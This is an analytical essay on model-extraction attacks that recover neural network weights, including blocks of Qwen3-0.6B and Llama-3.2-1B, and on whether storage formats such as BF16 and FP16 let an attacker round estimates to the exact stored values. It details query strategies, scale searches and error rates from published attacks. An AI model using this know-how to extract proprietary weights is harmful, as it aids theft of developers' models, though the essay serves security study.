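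With the example's error of 10⁻⁵, this helps very little, since any tiny FP16 weight has about a 0.2% chance of matching. It matters for more accurate attacks, where it can make tiny weights easier to match in FP16 than in BF16, although FP16 is normally harder. If σ is 5 × 10⁻⁹, a weight near 10⁻⁶ is almost certain to match in FP16 but has only about a 54% chance in BF16.

The fixed spacing also means that rounding recovers every FP16 entry, however small, if every error is below 2⁻²⁵. An error of 1.4 billionths, the largest in the 784-128-1 network that Carlini and colleagues recovered, would be small enough for any FP16 weight and for BF16 weights larger than about 0.0000005, but for FP32 weights only if they are larger than about 0.03.

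For a stored zero, the required accuracy depends heavily on the format. In FP16, any estimate within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of zero rounds to zero. In BF16, the smallest positive number is about 9 × 10⁻⁴¹, so even an estimate of 10⁻¹² rounds to a non-zero number. Boldo and colleagues point out that BF16 arithmetic does not always support subnormal numbers. Without them, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻³⁸, which makes no practical difference.

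An attacker could recover the zeros by setting every estimate below some threshold in magnitude to zero, but this would also erase any nonzero weights below the threshold. Floating-point formats also have a positive and a negative zero, which are numerically equal but differ in their sign bit. Bit-for-bit recovery requires the correct sign bit too, although the sign of a zero rarely affects the output.

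### From one entry to a whole matrix

An error rate that sounds negligible for one entry can still make an exact matrix unlikely. Suppose each entry independently has a one-in-a-million chance of rounding to the wrong number. For a matrix of a million entries, the chance that all of them are right is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so the matrix contains at least one wrong entry about 63% of the time. A Qwen3-0.6B block, with 9.4 million weights, would have about nine wrong entries on average, and a chance of less than 0.01% of having none.

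With Gaussian errors, a one-in-a-million failure rate requires σ to be about a tenth of a ULP. Lowering σ by another 15% reduces the failure rate to one in 100 million, which raises the chance of a perfect million-entry matrix from 37% to 99%. Removing the last few mismatches would therefore take only a small reduction in error, at least for weights of similar size. If every weight in the Qwen3-0.6B block were near 0.02, the error of 10⁻⁵ from the earlier example would be small enough to recover the whole block in BF16 with 99% probability, but the block's weights near zero prevent this.

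Real errors may not be independent or Gaussian. If they cluster, for example because one badly recovered unit causes errors across a whole row, more matrices will have no errors and the others will have many, even though the average error rate is the same. So the average match rate does not determine the probability of exact recovery.

### Errors that rounding cannot repair

Rounding moves an estimate by at most half the gap between adjacent representable values, so it can correct only small errors. In BF16, half a gap is less than 0.4% of the size of each entry, apart from subnormal numbers. Rounding a whole row of weights therefore changes the row by less than 0.4% of its Euclidean length.

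A recovered row that belongs to the wrong unit, or to none, needs a much larger change than rounding makes. Shi and Fu ran a Qwen3-0.6B block in BF16 and compared the directions of the recovered gate rows with those of the stored rows. The median cosine was above 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction, but the worst was about 0.05, which is almost a right angle. Rounding the entries of that worst row gives BF16 numbers almost unrelated to the stored ones.

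The number of units an attack recovers incorrectly can depend on the attack's random seed. Foerster and colleagues ran the same attack with four different seeds on the 16-unit second layer of one MNIST network. Three runs gave 4, 5 and 10 incorrect units, and the fourth gave none.

A wrong sign has a similar effect. If the stored BF16 weight is 0.02001953 and the estimate is −0.02, rounding gives −0.02001953, which has exactly the right magnitude but is 328 ULPs from the stored value.

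Sign errors in ReLU units also damage the network's function. Foerster and colleagues flipped signs in the second layer of a CIFAR10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 units. Flipping one unit lowered test accuracy, relative to the original network, to about 0.945. Flipping five lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.68, and flipping 28 to 0.268. A single wrong sign also made it impossible to recover the weights of the following layers.

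Foerster and colleagues propose using this failure to correct the signs. Their search, which does not involve rounding, would try every combination of the doubtful signs and discard those for which recovery of the next layer fails. In their tests a layer had at most ten uncertain or incorrect signs, which would mean up to 1,024 attempts.

A wrong scale is harder to recognise because it shifts all the entries of a row by the same percentage. Before the final refinement of their attack, Shi and Fu recovered the lengths of the gate rows in one Qwen3-0.6B layer with a median error of 0.17%. If a row's length were off by 0.17% and its direction were exact, every normal BF16 entry would still round correctly, since the tolerance is never below 0.195%, but in FP16 every entry larger than about 0.00002 would round to the wrong value.

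With an error of 0.3% in BF16, only the row's entries in roughly the lower third of each binade would still round to their stored values. Large weights would therefore fail about as often as small ones.

The three kinds of error therefore leave different patterns of mismatches. Random error of similar size across all weights affects the smallest weights first. A small error of scale affects weights near the top of every binade, and a wrong unit causes mismatches in nearly a whole row or column. Shi and Fu use the storage format to help choose the scale of a value row and its output column, but this requires good estimates of both.

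### When the declared format is wrong

Shi and Fu give their attack the correct storage format and do not test it with a wrong one. The effect of using the wrong format depends on which numbers each format contains. FP32 contains every BF16 and FP16 number. FP16 contains the BF16 numbers between about 0.0000076 and FP16's upper limit of 65,504, but BF16 contains only some of the FP16 numbers.

If the declared format is too coarse, it may not be able to represent the stored value. Suppose the target has FP32 weights but the attacker rounds to BF16. BF16 can represent an FP32 weight exactly only if the weight's last 16 fraction bits are all zero. If those bits are evenly distributed, this happens about once in 65,536 weights, so even perfect estimates would give only about 15 exact matches in a matrix of a million entries. Every rounded entry could still be within half a BF16 ULP of the stored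 value, so a small ULP distance in the wrong format does not establish exact recovery.

If the declared format is finer than the weights' actual precision, rounding can still return the stored value, but the recovered weight must be closer to it than necessary. This can happen when a file correctly labelled FP32 contains weights converted from BF16. For a weight near 0.02 and an error of σ = 10⁻⁵, rounding to FP32 returns the stored value 0.007% of the time, while rounding to BF16 does so almost every time.

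Anyone who has the file can check whether its FP32 weights were converted from BF16 or FP16. A BF16 number stored as FP32 ends in 16 zero bits, and a normal FP16 number stored as FP32 ends in at least 13. A single FP32 weight could end in 16 zeros by coincidence, but the probability that ten weights with evenly distributed bits all do is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

An attacker who has only estimates may still be able to tell whether the weights are BF16 numbers. If the weights near 0.02 are BF16 numbers and the estimation error has a standard deviation σ of 10⁻⁵, the estimates will lie 0.000008 from the nearest BF16 number on average. If the weights have no relation to BF16, the average distance will be about 0.00003. A few hundred estimates would make the difference clear. The test stops working once the error is as large as the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers, because the estimates then no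 longer cluster around those numbers.

In Shi and Fu's attack, the declared format affects only the final stage, which chooses the scale and rounds. If the declared format was wrong, anyone who kept the unrounded estimates can repeat that stage with another format, without making new queries.

### Which copy is the reference?

The same model may exist in several copies whose stored weights have different values. For example, a developer may train it with FP32 weights, release a BF16 file, and serve customers an 8-bit or 4-bit version that uses less memory.

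Low-bit versions often store small integers together with a scale for each block of weights. The weight used in the computation is the integer times the scale. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.07. A 4-bit version that uses the integers from −7 to 7 could have a scale of 0.01. An 8-bit version that uses −127 to 127 could have a scale of 0.07/127, about 0.000551. A weight of 0.0213 in the same block would then have these values:

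| Copy | Stored form | Value | Distance from the BF16 release after rounding to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 training weights | floating-point number | 0.0213 (to the nearest FP32 number) | 0 ULP |
| BF16 release | floating-point number | 0.02124023 | 0 ULP |
| 8-bit served version | 39 × 0.000551 | 0.02150 | 2 ULP |
| 4-bit served version | 2 × 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 ULP |

Queries give information about the copy that answers them. A perfect attack on the 4-bit version would recover 0.02, which would count as wrong only because it was compared with the BF16 release. Better queries could not recover the BF16 value, because 87 different BF16 numbers between 0.015 and 0.025 all become the integer 2 in this block.

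Someone who has the FP32 training weights can produce the BF16 release by rounding if they know the conversion rule. They can also produce the 4-bit version if they know how the developer chose the blocks and scales. Recovering the FP32 weights from the BF16 release is generally impossible, because each normal BF16 number stands for about 65,536 FP32 numbers, and someone querying a model that runs on the BF16 copy cannot determine which of them was in the training file.

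The half-gap rule also changes for block formats. Within the 4-bit block, neighbouring values are 0.01 apart whether the weights are zero, small or large, so an estimate with an error below 0.005 gives the correct integer if the scale is known. The scale is also a stored number, with its own format and tolerance, so an attacker could recover every integer correctly and still have the wrong scale.

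Different files can also contain the same weights. If all the integers in a block are even, halving them and doubling the scale leaves every product unchanged. Anyone making a claim about low-bit weights therefore has to say whether it concerns the products or the integers and scales in the file. The rule for choosing the scale may remove this ambiguity. In the example, the largest weight always becomes 7 or −7, so the integers cannot all be even.

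The weights a model computes with can differ from the stored ones even without a separate low-bit file. One of Shi and Fu's targets, AMD-Llama-135M, stores its weights in FP32 but multiplies matrices in TF32, which uses only 10 of the 23 fraction bits. About 8,192 neighbouring FP32 numbers become the same TF32 number. If a weight enters the computation only through these multiplications, all of those numbers give identical outputs, so no set of queries can distinguish them. An attack could therefore recover every weight at TF32 precision and still match very few entries in the FP32 file.

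Shi and Fu compare their results with the published weight files, and for Qwen3-0.6B they state which revision they used. This is sensible when the experimenter runs the target from that file, but a commercial service may run a copy that differs from the public file. A claim that an attack recovered "the model's weights" has to specify which copy, because the same estimates can match one copy exactly and be wrong for most entries of another.

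## Can the storage format settle the scale that behaviour leaves open?

Queries leave one number undetermined for each GLU unit, the scale shared between its value row and its output column. The half-gap rule doesn't help until that scale is chosen. The storage format narrows the choice, because very few of the infinitely many possible scales make every entry of both vectors a number the format can store.

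### Which rescalings stay on the grid

A normal BF16 number is an integer from 128 to 255 times a power of two. Here are three BF16 weights, doubled and tripled.

| Stored weight | As an integer times a power of two | Times 2 | Times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0200195 | 164 × 2⁻¹³ | 164 × 2⁻¹² | 246 × 2⁻¹² |
| 0.0189209 | 155 × 2⁻¹³ | 155 × 2⁻¹² | 232.5 × 2⁻¹² |
| 0.0122681 | 201 × 2⁻¹⁴ | 201 × 2⁻¹³ | 150.75 × 2⁻¹² |

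Doubling changes only the exponents and keeps all the fraction bits. Tripling happens to leave the first weight on the BF16 grid, but the other two would need fractional multipliers, which BF16 does not have. Only 43 of the 128 integer multipliers give weights that stay on the grid when tripled. For a row of 1,024 weights with evenly distributed fraction bits, the chance that every weight stays on the grid is about 10⁻⁴⁸⁵.

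Other factors fail for a similar reason. An irrational factor takes every non-zero weight off the grid. Any positive rational factor is a power of two times p/q, where p and q are odd and have no common divisor greater than 1. The value row stays on the grid only if q divides all its integers, and the output column only if p divides all its integers. Unless p and q are both 1, at least one of the two vectors must contain only multiples of the same odd number greater than 1, which is extremely unlikely for long vectors of trained weights. The argument also holds for FP16 and FP32, which only use larger integers.

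That leaves powers of two, with or without a change of sign. Numerical programmers have long relied on the fact that scaling by these factors is exact. The matrix-scaling routine *dgeequb.f* in LAPACK, a standard linear-algebra library, uses only powers of the number base as scale factors because they add no rounding error, barring overflow and underflow.

Underflow is irrelevant for ordinary BF16 weights, but in FP16 it could help determine the scale. Every FP16 number is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, so halving an odd multiple gives a number that FP16 cannot store. If the value row and the output column each contain an odd multiple, neither vector can be halved, and the power of two is fixed. For vectors of 1,024 Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.02, this would happen in about 84% of units. To use it, an attacker would need to estimate the weights with errors below 2⁻²⁵.

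### The search in Shi and Fu's attack

Shi and Fu turn this idea into the last stage of their attack. Let a be a recovered value row and b the matching output column. For each candidate scale α, they compute

r(α) = ‖αa − Q(αa)‖² / ‖αa‖² + ‖b/α − Q(b/α)‖² / ‖b/α‖²

where Q rounds every entry to the declared storage format and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The score measures how much rounding changes the two vectors relative to their lengths. If the estimates were perfect, it would be zero at the stored scale.

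The search is centred on α₀ = √(‖b‖/‖a‖), which makes the two vectors equally long. In their four finite-precision runs, Shi and Fu try 513 values from α₀/√2 to √2·α₀, each the same percentage above the last. They choose the value with the lowest score, without using the stored weights, and round both vectors at that scale. The gate row has no free scale, so they round it directly.

The range spans a factor of two because doubling α leaves the score unchanged. Every scale therefore has an equivalent inside the range, and the first and last candidates are equivalent to each other.

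The search chooses the power of two by assuming that the row and column have similar lengths. If one stored vector is more than twice as long as the other, the search picks the wrong power. This can easily happen in a partial recovery. Shi and Fu's largest Qwen3-0.6B recoveries cover all 1,024 entries of each value row but only 128 entries of each output column. If the entries are of similar size, the row is about 2.8 times as long as the partial column, and the same search would return the row at half its stored size and the column at double. This would not lower Shi and Fu's match rates, because they undo powers of two before comparing entries, but an attacker without the original file could not do that.

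### Are 513 candidates enough?

Shi and Fu do not analyse the resolution of their search, so the calculation here is not theirs. It assumes that the estimates are perfect apart from the unknown scale.

The 513 candidates divide a factor of two into 512 steps, so each is 2^(1/512) times the one before, or about 0.135% larger. If the correct scale lies halfway between two candidates, the nearest is off by about 0.068%.

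| Format | Strictest tolerance | Units with a candidate within it | Candidates needed to cover every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.195% | all | about 180 |
| FP16 | 0.024% | 36% | about 1,420 |
| FP32 | 0.0000030% | 0.004% | about 11.6 million |

In BF16 the search is fine enough, with almost two thirds of the strictest tolerance left over for other errors.

In FP16, the search tries too few candidate scales, and the score makes this slightly worse. At an unrelated scale, the entries land at random positions between grid numbers, and rounding changes each vector by roughly 0.02% of its length. A candidate that misses the correct scale by more than this therefore scores no better than an arbitrary one. The search would get only about 30% of units right, and for most of the others it would choose a scale unrelated to the stored one. Trying a few thousand candidates would fix this with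 little extra computation.

An attacker could also avoid sampling. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026), which is about choosing scales for low-bit models, divides the possible scales into intervals in which each weight keeps the same rounded value. A search can then check every interval. The scales can be divided the same way for floating-point grids, although FP32 would have an enormous number of intervals.

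### Recovery errors can hide the right scale

A finer search helps only if the estimates are accurate enough for the correct scale to stand out. Errors about as large as the gap between neighbouring grid numbers hide both the correct scale and whether the weights are BF16 numbers at all.

Suppose all the entries have the same gap and independent Gaussian errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of a gap, the average squared rounding change is 35% lower at the correct scale than at an unrelated one. At half a gap, it is only 0.9% lower. For a row and column of 1,024 entries each, the score varies by chance by about 2% between unrelated candidates, and the lowest of 512 would typically be about 6% below average. The correct scale would therefore be easy to find with errors of a quarter of a gap, but could not be picked out with errors of half a gap.

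Near-zero weights, where the gaps between storable values are narrowest, interfere little with finding the scale. A weight near 0.0005 contributes about a thousand times less to the score than one near 0.02. The large weights can therefore make the scale clear even when the small ones are too inaccurate to round correctly.

For FP32, a quarter of a gap is at most 3 parts in 100 million. Shi and Fu's one run with both storage and computation in FP32, on a block of T5-v1.1-small, ended with a median output error of 0.3%. Output error is not the same as weight error, but 0.3% is about 100,000 times too large. Testing 12 million candidates instead of 513 would only produce more scores that are uninformative about the stored scale. If the attacker stores the estimates in FP32, they are already on the grid, so α = 1 gets a perfect score whether or not it is correct.

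*Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026) tests this principle experimentally, although for repair rather than extraction. The experiment used SmolVLM-256M, a small model that answers questions about images, with weights stored in BF16. Among other damage, Aluguvelly multiplied a quarter of the rows in one matrix by unknown factors, using FP32 arithmetic. A coding agent could read the damaged weights but not the originals. For each affected row, it looked for a factor that would return the weights to the BF16 grid when divided out, then divided by that factor and rounded. In all six sessions, the agent restored all 1,769,472 rescaled weights exactly.

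The agent also had to choose the power of two, and it picked the one that brought each row's length closest to that of the undamaged rows. Someone extracting a network from scratch has no undamaged rows to compare with.

Aluguvelly then replaced the low 16 bits of every damaged weight with random bits, chosen so that the weight still rounded to the same BF16 number. This introduced errors comparable with the BF16 gap. The agent now returned almost none of the damaged weights to their stored values (at most two per session), but it still raised the model's accuracy by 41 percentage points, compared with 45 before.

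Some evidence of the scale can survive even when the rescaled weights are rounded to BF16. Multiplying a row of weights by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then rounding leaves up to 22 of the 128 possible fraction patterns unused in that row. Aluguvelly compares this to the gaps left in an image's stored values when it is saved twice as a JPEG. In two of six sessions on a second model, LFM2-VL-450M, the factors were worked out from rounded weights and 87% of the rescaled weights were restored. The factors in that model were larger, and each applied to 64 rows.

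### ReLU networks

In principle, the same search should work for ReLU units. A first-layer unit in the 784-128-1 network has 784 incoming weights and a bias, all multiplied by the same unknown constant. In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden units depends on the scales of both, so an attacker would have to find the first layer's scales before moving to the next layer. A factor-of-two error in one layer would not prevent this, because the next layer's weights would still be on the grid.

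No published query-only attack appears to use the storage format to recover a unit's scale. *Normal Alignment* (2026), an attack on networks that return only class labels, treats positive rescaling as an unavoidable symmetry and does not try to recover the scale. *Navigating the Deep* adjusts the scales, but does so to protect numerical precision. In one network with eight hidden layers of eight units, the non-zero scaling factors in the second layer ranged from 0.56 to 161.71. Without normalisation, two of the eight weights recovered for a unit in the next layer came out as zero.

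The choice of targets may explain the lack of interest. Carlini and colleagues assumed FP64 weights, for which the strictest tolerance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the weight, far smaller than their attack's error. For BF16 weights computed in FP64, an attack with an error like their 1.4 billionths could easily find the scale.

Physical measurements can leave the same power of two undetermined. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) timed floating-point multiplications on a microcontroller. The timing depended on the fraction bits but not the exponents. They recovered the leading fraction bits of each weight and then the exponents relative to one another. In their example neuron, every recovered weight was about four times too large, and the timings gave no way to correct this.

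### Integer weights with an unknown scale

Values stored in a low-bit format with even spacing always fit a finer grid too. For example, whole multiples of 0.01 are also whole multiples of 0.005. The attacker therefore needs to know the allowed range of integers or the rule that set the scale.

The rule for choosing the scale can help an attacker estimate it closely. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks that use electromagnetic emissions, notes that developers commonly derive the scale from the largest absolute weight. In a 4-bit block with integers from −7 to 7, the attacker can then estimate the scale by dividing the largest recovered absolute weight by 7. If the other weight estimates were exact, an error of up to about 7% in that scale would still give the right integers. For an 8-bit block with integers up to 127, the limit is about 0.4%.

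If each block lies within one value row, a GLU unit's free scale multiplies only the block scales and leaves these integers unchanged. Recovering the file exactly would then require finding the stored block scales. A row of 1,024 weights in blocks of 32 has 32 block scales, which should be enough to rule out every factor except a power of two, provided the estimates are accurate and the developer stored the block scales in a known floating-point format.

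Maji and colleagues show how integers can fix the scale, again using timing measurements. They varied one input at a time and noted where the unit switched on or off. This gives only the ratio of the bias to each weight, rounded up, and multiplying the weights and bias by the same constant would leave these ratios unchanged. In their example, the weights are 4-bit integers, the bias is an 8-bit integer, and one of the ratios is 108. A weight of size 2 would require a bias of at least 215, which is out of range, so the weight must have size 1 and the bias size 108. Sometimes more than one solution fits, and the attacker then needs further measurements. Maji and colleagues report that they exactly recovered a two-layer fixed-point network for recognising digits.

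No published query-only attack appears to recover stored integers when the scale is unknown. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack networks that compute in fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers that become too large wrap around. They use the resulting jumps in the output to recover all the parameters, but they do not claim in the abstract that the recovered values match the stored integers exactly.

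### A full change of basis

The final projection of a language model is much harder, because an unknown k × k matrix G mixes all its columns. Shi and Fu distinguish this ambiguity from the scaling that their search resolves, and they offer no method for removing it.

The storage grid rules out most choices of G. Adding two columns, for example, usually takes entries off the BF16 grid. The sum of 164 × 2⁻¹³ and 201 × 2⁻¹⁴ is 529 × 2⁻¹⁴, which BF16 can't store exactly because 529 is odd and needs 10 significant bits, and BF16 has only 8. Reordering columns, flipping their signs and multiplying them by powers of two would still be possible. An integer grid would exclude far less, because the sum of two integers is always an integer.

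G is hard to find. Each stored column is a combination of k recovered columns, so for k = 1,024 there are 1,024 unknown coefficients instead of one. Trying 513 values for each would mean about 10²⁷⁷⁵ combinations for a single column. Checking a proposed column would be easy, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives it many more entries than there are unknowns. But an attacker could not find the column by trying values one after another, as with a single scale, and would need a way to construct it directly.

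## What has been recovered when the target computes in high precision?

An attacker needs accurate estimates to choose a unit's scale and round its weights correctly. The most accurate estimates come from targets that compute in FP64 and return FP64 numbers. Query attacks often compare the outputs for nearly identical inputs, and these outputs differ so little that returning them in 16 bits could erase the difference.

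### Reading weights from the folds

Jagielski and colleagues attacked ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and Carlini and colleagues extended the method to deeper ones. Both attacks look for critical points, where the input to one hidden unit is exactly zero. The unit switches between inactive and active there, which creates a fold in the network's function.

Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1) and has an outgoing weight of 3. It adds nothing to the slope of the output while it is inactive, but once active it adds 2 × 3 = 6 in the x₁ direction and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in the x₂ direction. The attacker measures the slopes on both sides of the fold and subtracts them. Close to the fold, every other unit contributes the same slope on both sides, so their contributions cancel.

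The differences of 6 and 1.5 imply that the first weight is four times the second, but the weights could be 2 and 0.5 or 4 and 1 because of the rescaling symmetry. The bias then follows because the unit's input is zero at the critical point, and further queries determine the signs.

The attacker finds critical points by moving along a random line through the input space and looking for changes in the function's slope. If a stretch of the line contains only one critical point, the function consists of two straight pieces there, and the attacker can calculate where they meet. Jagielski and colleagues say this locates the critical point to more than 20 bits of precision with a fixed number of queries, whereas repeatedly halving the interval needs more queries for every extra bit. Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, they can find the output layer by solving linear equations.

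### One bad estimate in ten thousand

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attack on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five networks of each size. For MNIST networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, the copy assigned the same label as the target to all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, agreement fell to 99.98%, or two images in 10,000 labeled differently. The copy's first weight matrix matched the target's to an average precision of 23 bits, about one part in 8 million.

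That average does not show how far off the worst weights are. About one in 10,000 slope estimates was wrong, which made the corresponding weight significantly wrong. One wrong weight should not do much harm by itself, but the attack uses a unit's weights to calculate its bias, and a wrong bias affects the unit's input on every query. At this rate, about ten of the 100,352 weights in the first layer of a 784-128-1 network would be wrong.

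In the worst case, the copy of a network with 128 hidden units agreed with the target on only 80% of labels. Jagielski and colleagues then kept the recovered first-layer weights fixed and trained a new output layer and a correction to the biases, which raised agreement to 99.75%. This improved the copy's behaviour but left the errors in the first-layer weights unchanged.

Their average weight error for one network was 0.0000009. A single error of 0.3, the size that Carlini and colleagues later found for this attack, would raise the average over 25,088 weights to about 0.000012. So either this network had no such error, or the average left out outliers.

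### Refining the estimates

Slopes calculated from nearby inputs have limited precision. Carlini and colleagues found that they could therefore recover the first layer to only about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. To attack the second layer, they had to calculate its inputs using the recovered first layer, and the error grew to 10⁻⁴. An error that large can prevent recovery of the third layer altogether.

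They therefore added a refinement step that uses the positions of the folds. The attacker uses the recovered weights to calculate several inputs that should lie on a unit's fold. If the weights are slightly wrong, the target's real fold is a small distance away, and a short search with new queries finds it. At each corrected point the unit's input is zero, which gives one linear equation for its weights. Solving these equations together gives a better estimate of the weights.

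The search sometimes finds the fold of a different unit. Carlini and colleagues use a solver that tolerates such outliers, and they keep the old weights if the new ones are no better. Refinement reduced the relative error from 2⁻¹⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁵) to 2⁻³⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻¹¹) or less.

If that relative error applied to every entry, the unrefined estimates would round correctly in BF16 and FP16, whose strictest tolerances are 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻¹². The refined estimates would also round correctly in FP32, which requires 2⁻²⁵. FP64 requires 2⁻⁵⁴, about 500,000 times stricter than 2⁻³⁵.

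Here are some of their results, with the earlier attack for comparison. The output error is the largest they found on a billion random inputs.

| Network | Attack | Queries | Largest output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 9.2 | 0.31 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 600,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
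| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 230,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 370,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The earlier attack had almost perfect label agreement in its own tests, but its largest output error here was 9.2. A few wrong biases can affect the largest output error far more than they affect label agreement.

Output error is also a poor guide to weight error. In the 784-32-1 network that Carlini and colleagues recovered, the largest output error is 2.6 times the largest weight error, probably because errors in hundreds of weights add up. In the three deeper networks, the largest weight error is 24 to 104 times the largest output error, perhaps because the units with the largest weight errors are rarely active or have small outgoing weights.

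Weight errors can support a stronger claim about behaviour than random tests can. Carlini and colleagues followed the errors through the layers of the 80-40-20-1 copy and calculated that its output is never off by more than 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ on the inputs they considered. This bound is about 35 times the largest error they observed. An attacker could not do this calculation, because it requires the target's weights.

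None of these recoveries is storage-exact in FP64. For a weight of 0.02, the largest error in the 80-40-20-1 network is about 320,000 times the gap between neighbouring FP64 numbers. If this network had FP32 weights but still computed in FP64, an error of that size would be small enough to recover exactly every weight above about 0.00003 in magnitude. The attacker would first have to find the scales, which Carlini and colleagues set using the target's weights.

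### Which steps need the extra precision?

Foerster and colleagues recovered a layer's weights, up to sign and scale, with errors between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ before refinement. Refinement is meant to reduce these errors to about 10⁻¹⁵. To test whether the later steps of the attack need that accuracy, they converted the recovered weights to lower precision while the target continued to compute in FP64.

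Sign recovery worked about equally well with FP64, FP32 and FP16 weights. The step starts from a critical point, an input on a unit's fold, moves it a little in two opposite directions, and checks which move changes the output more. A small error in the weights rarely changes the recovered sign. FP32 was faster than FP64, while FP16 was slower because more attempts failed and had to restart from another critical point. Occasionally an FP32 run got stuck and the FP16 settings allowed it to finish.

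Recovering the next layer was more sensitive to precision. In one MNIST network, the next layer had errors of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ when the earlier layers were in FP64 and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ when they were in FP32, a loss of about one decimal digit of accuracy. Foerster and colleagues worry that this loss could build up in deeper networks. They suggest refining each layer while attacking the next one, then replacing the rough weights when the refined ones are ready.

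They describe errors of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ as FP32 precision, but errors in this range don't guarantee exact recovery of FP32 weights. For a weight of 0.02, an error of 10⁻⁸ is more than five times the gap between adjacent FP32 values. It is less than a thousandth of the FP16 gap, so if the target stored its weights in FP16, rounding the same estimate would recover the weight exactly.

Depth causes a problem besides numerical error. A unit in a later layer receives zero from each inactive unit in the previous layer, so a critical point gives no information about the weights on those connections. The attacker needs several critical points of the same unit, with each unit in the previous layer active at one or more of them. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, Foerster and colleagues recovered the second layer in about eight minutes on average. After 36 hours on the fourth layer,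 they had recovered six units, and after 36 hours on the eighth, they had recovered none.

*Navigating the Deep*, which aims only for functional equivalence, later extracted at least eight layers, in part by rescaling recovered layers.

### What curvature and paired inputs reveal about a GLU block

GLU blocks with a smooth activation such as SiLU have no folds, so Shi and Fu use curvature, meaning how the slope of the output changes from place to place. They divide the unknowns of each unit into four parts:

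- the line along which the gate row g points
- the length of the gate row
- its orientation, meaning which of the two ways along the line it points
- the coupling, which is the output column p multiplied by the value row u

Curvature gives the line. For any two input coordinates a and b, the attacker makes four queries and calculates

[ f(x + hₐ + h_b) − f(x + hₐ − h_b) − f(x − hₐ + h_b) + f(x − hₐ − h_b) ] / 4h²

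where hₐ and h_b are steps of size h along the two coordinates. This estimates how the slope along a changes when b changes. Repeating it for every pair of coordinates fills a matrix called the Hessian. One hidden unit contributes

pₖ · [ σ″(g·x)(u·x) ggᵀ + σ′(g·x)(guᵀ + ugᵀ) ]

to the Hessian of output k. The matrix ggᵀ contains every product of two entries of g. For g = (1, 2), its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4), both multiples of g. There is no matching uuᵀ term, because the value row is outside the activation.

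Changing x or k changes the coefficients of these matrices but not the matrices themselves. The attack therefore collects Hessians for many inputs and outputs, estimates the space they span, and searches for directions q for which qqᵀ lies in that space. The gate directions satisfy this condition. Since g and −g give the same ggᵀ, the search cannot determine the sign of g.

Paired queries at x and −x supply the remaining parts. For example, we can compare a unit that has g·x = 1, u·x = 2 and an outgoing weight of 1 with the same unit after reversing its gate row.

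| Gate row | f(x) | f(−x) | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1.462 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.462 |
| −g | −0.538 | −1.462 | −1 | 0.462 |

Half the difference is the same in both rows, so Shi and Fu can use it to fit the gate lengths and couplings before they know any orientations. They separate length from coupling by comparing small inputs with large ones.

Half the sum changes sign when the gate row does. Once the lengths and couplings are known, the only unknowns left in it are the orientations of the units. These enter linearly, so the attack can solve for all of them at once. It then returns to the Hessians to improve the gate directions.

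The search requires the number of hidden units as input, because it stops when it has found that many distinct directions. It found too few in three of six Qwen3-0.6B layers. Shi and Fu then searched the part of the saved Hessians that the known directions did not explain, which required no new queries.

### Results on three language models

Shi and Fu converted each target's BF16 weights to FP64 and ran single blocks in FP64. They measured relative output error, which is the length of the difference between the two output vectors divided by the length of the target's output vector.

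For Qwen3-0.6B, the extraction began with 192 of the block's 1,024 inputs and 128 of its 1,024 outputs. The Hessians alone took about 9.4 million queries. In all six layers, every gate row had the correct orientation, the median error in gate length was 0.13% to 0.20%, and the median output error was 0.08% to 0.14%.

They then added the other 832 inputs in steps. Calculating the full Hessians for 1,024 inputs would have taken about 268 million queries, so they measured curvature only along selected directions. A final stage, called forward polish, adjusted the weights directly to reduce the difference between the copy's outputs and the target's. The whole process took about 28.5 million queries for each of three layers.

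The median output error fell to between 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the layer. The larger error came from a layer where the usual procedure had stalled and needed a separate repair. But only 84% to 97% of the entries in each recovered matrix were within one BF16 ULP of the stored value, and not all of those were exact.

The target from Llama-3.2-1B was a block with 8,192 hidden units. On 256 of the block's 2,048 inputs and 128 of its outputs, every recovered gate direction matched a stored one, with a lowest cosine similarity of 0.99993, and the median output error was 0.2%. The first attempt to extend the recovery to 512 inputs damaged the columns that Shi and Fu had already recovered. A second method held those columns fixed and reached a median output error of 0.097%.

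After rounding to BF16, 81.1% of the roughly 9.4 million entries in this partial recovery matched exactly, 95.8% were within one ULP and 97.6% were within two. About 1.8 million entries were therefore wrong, and about 226,000 of those were off by more than two ULP.

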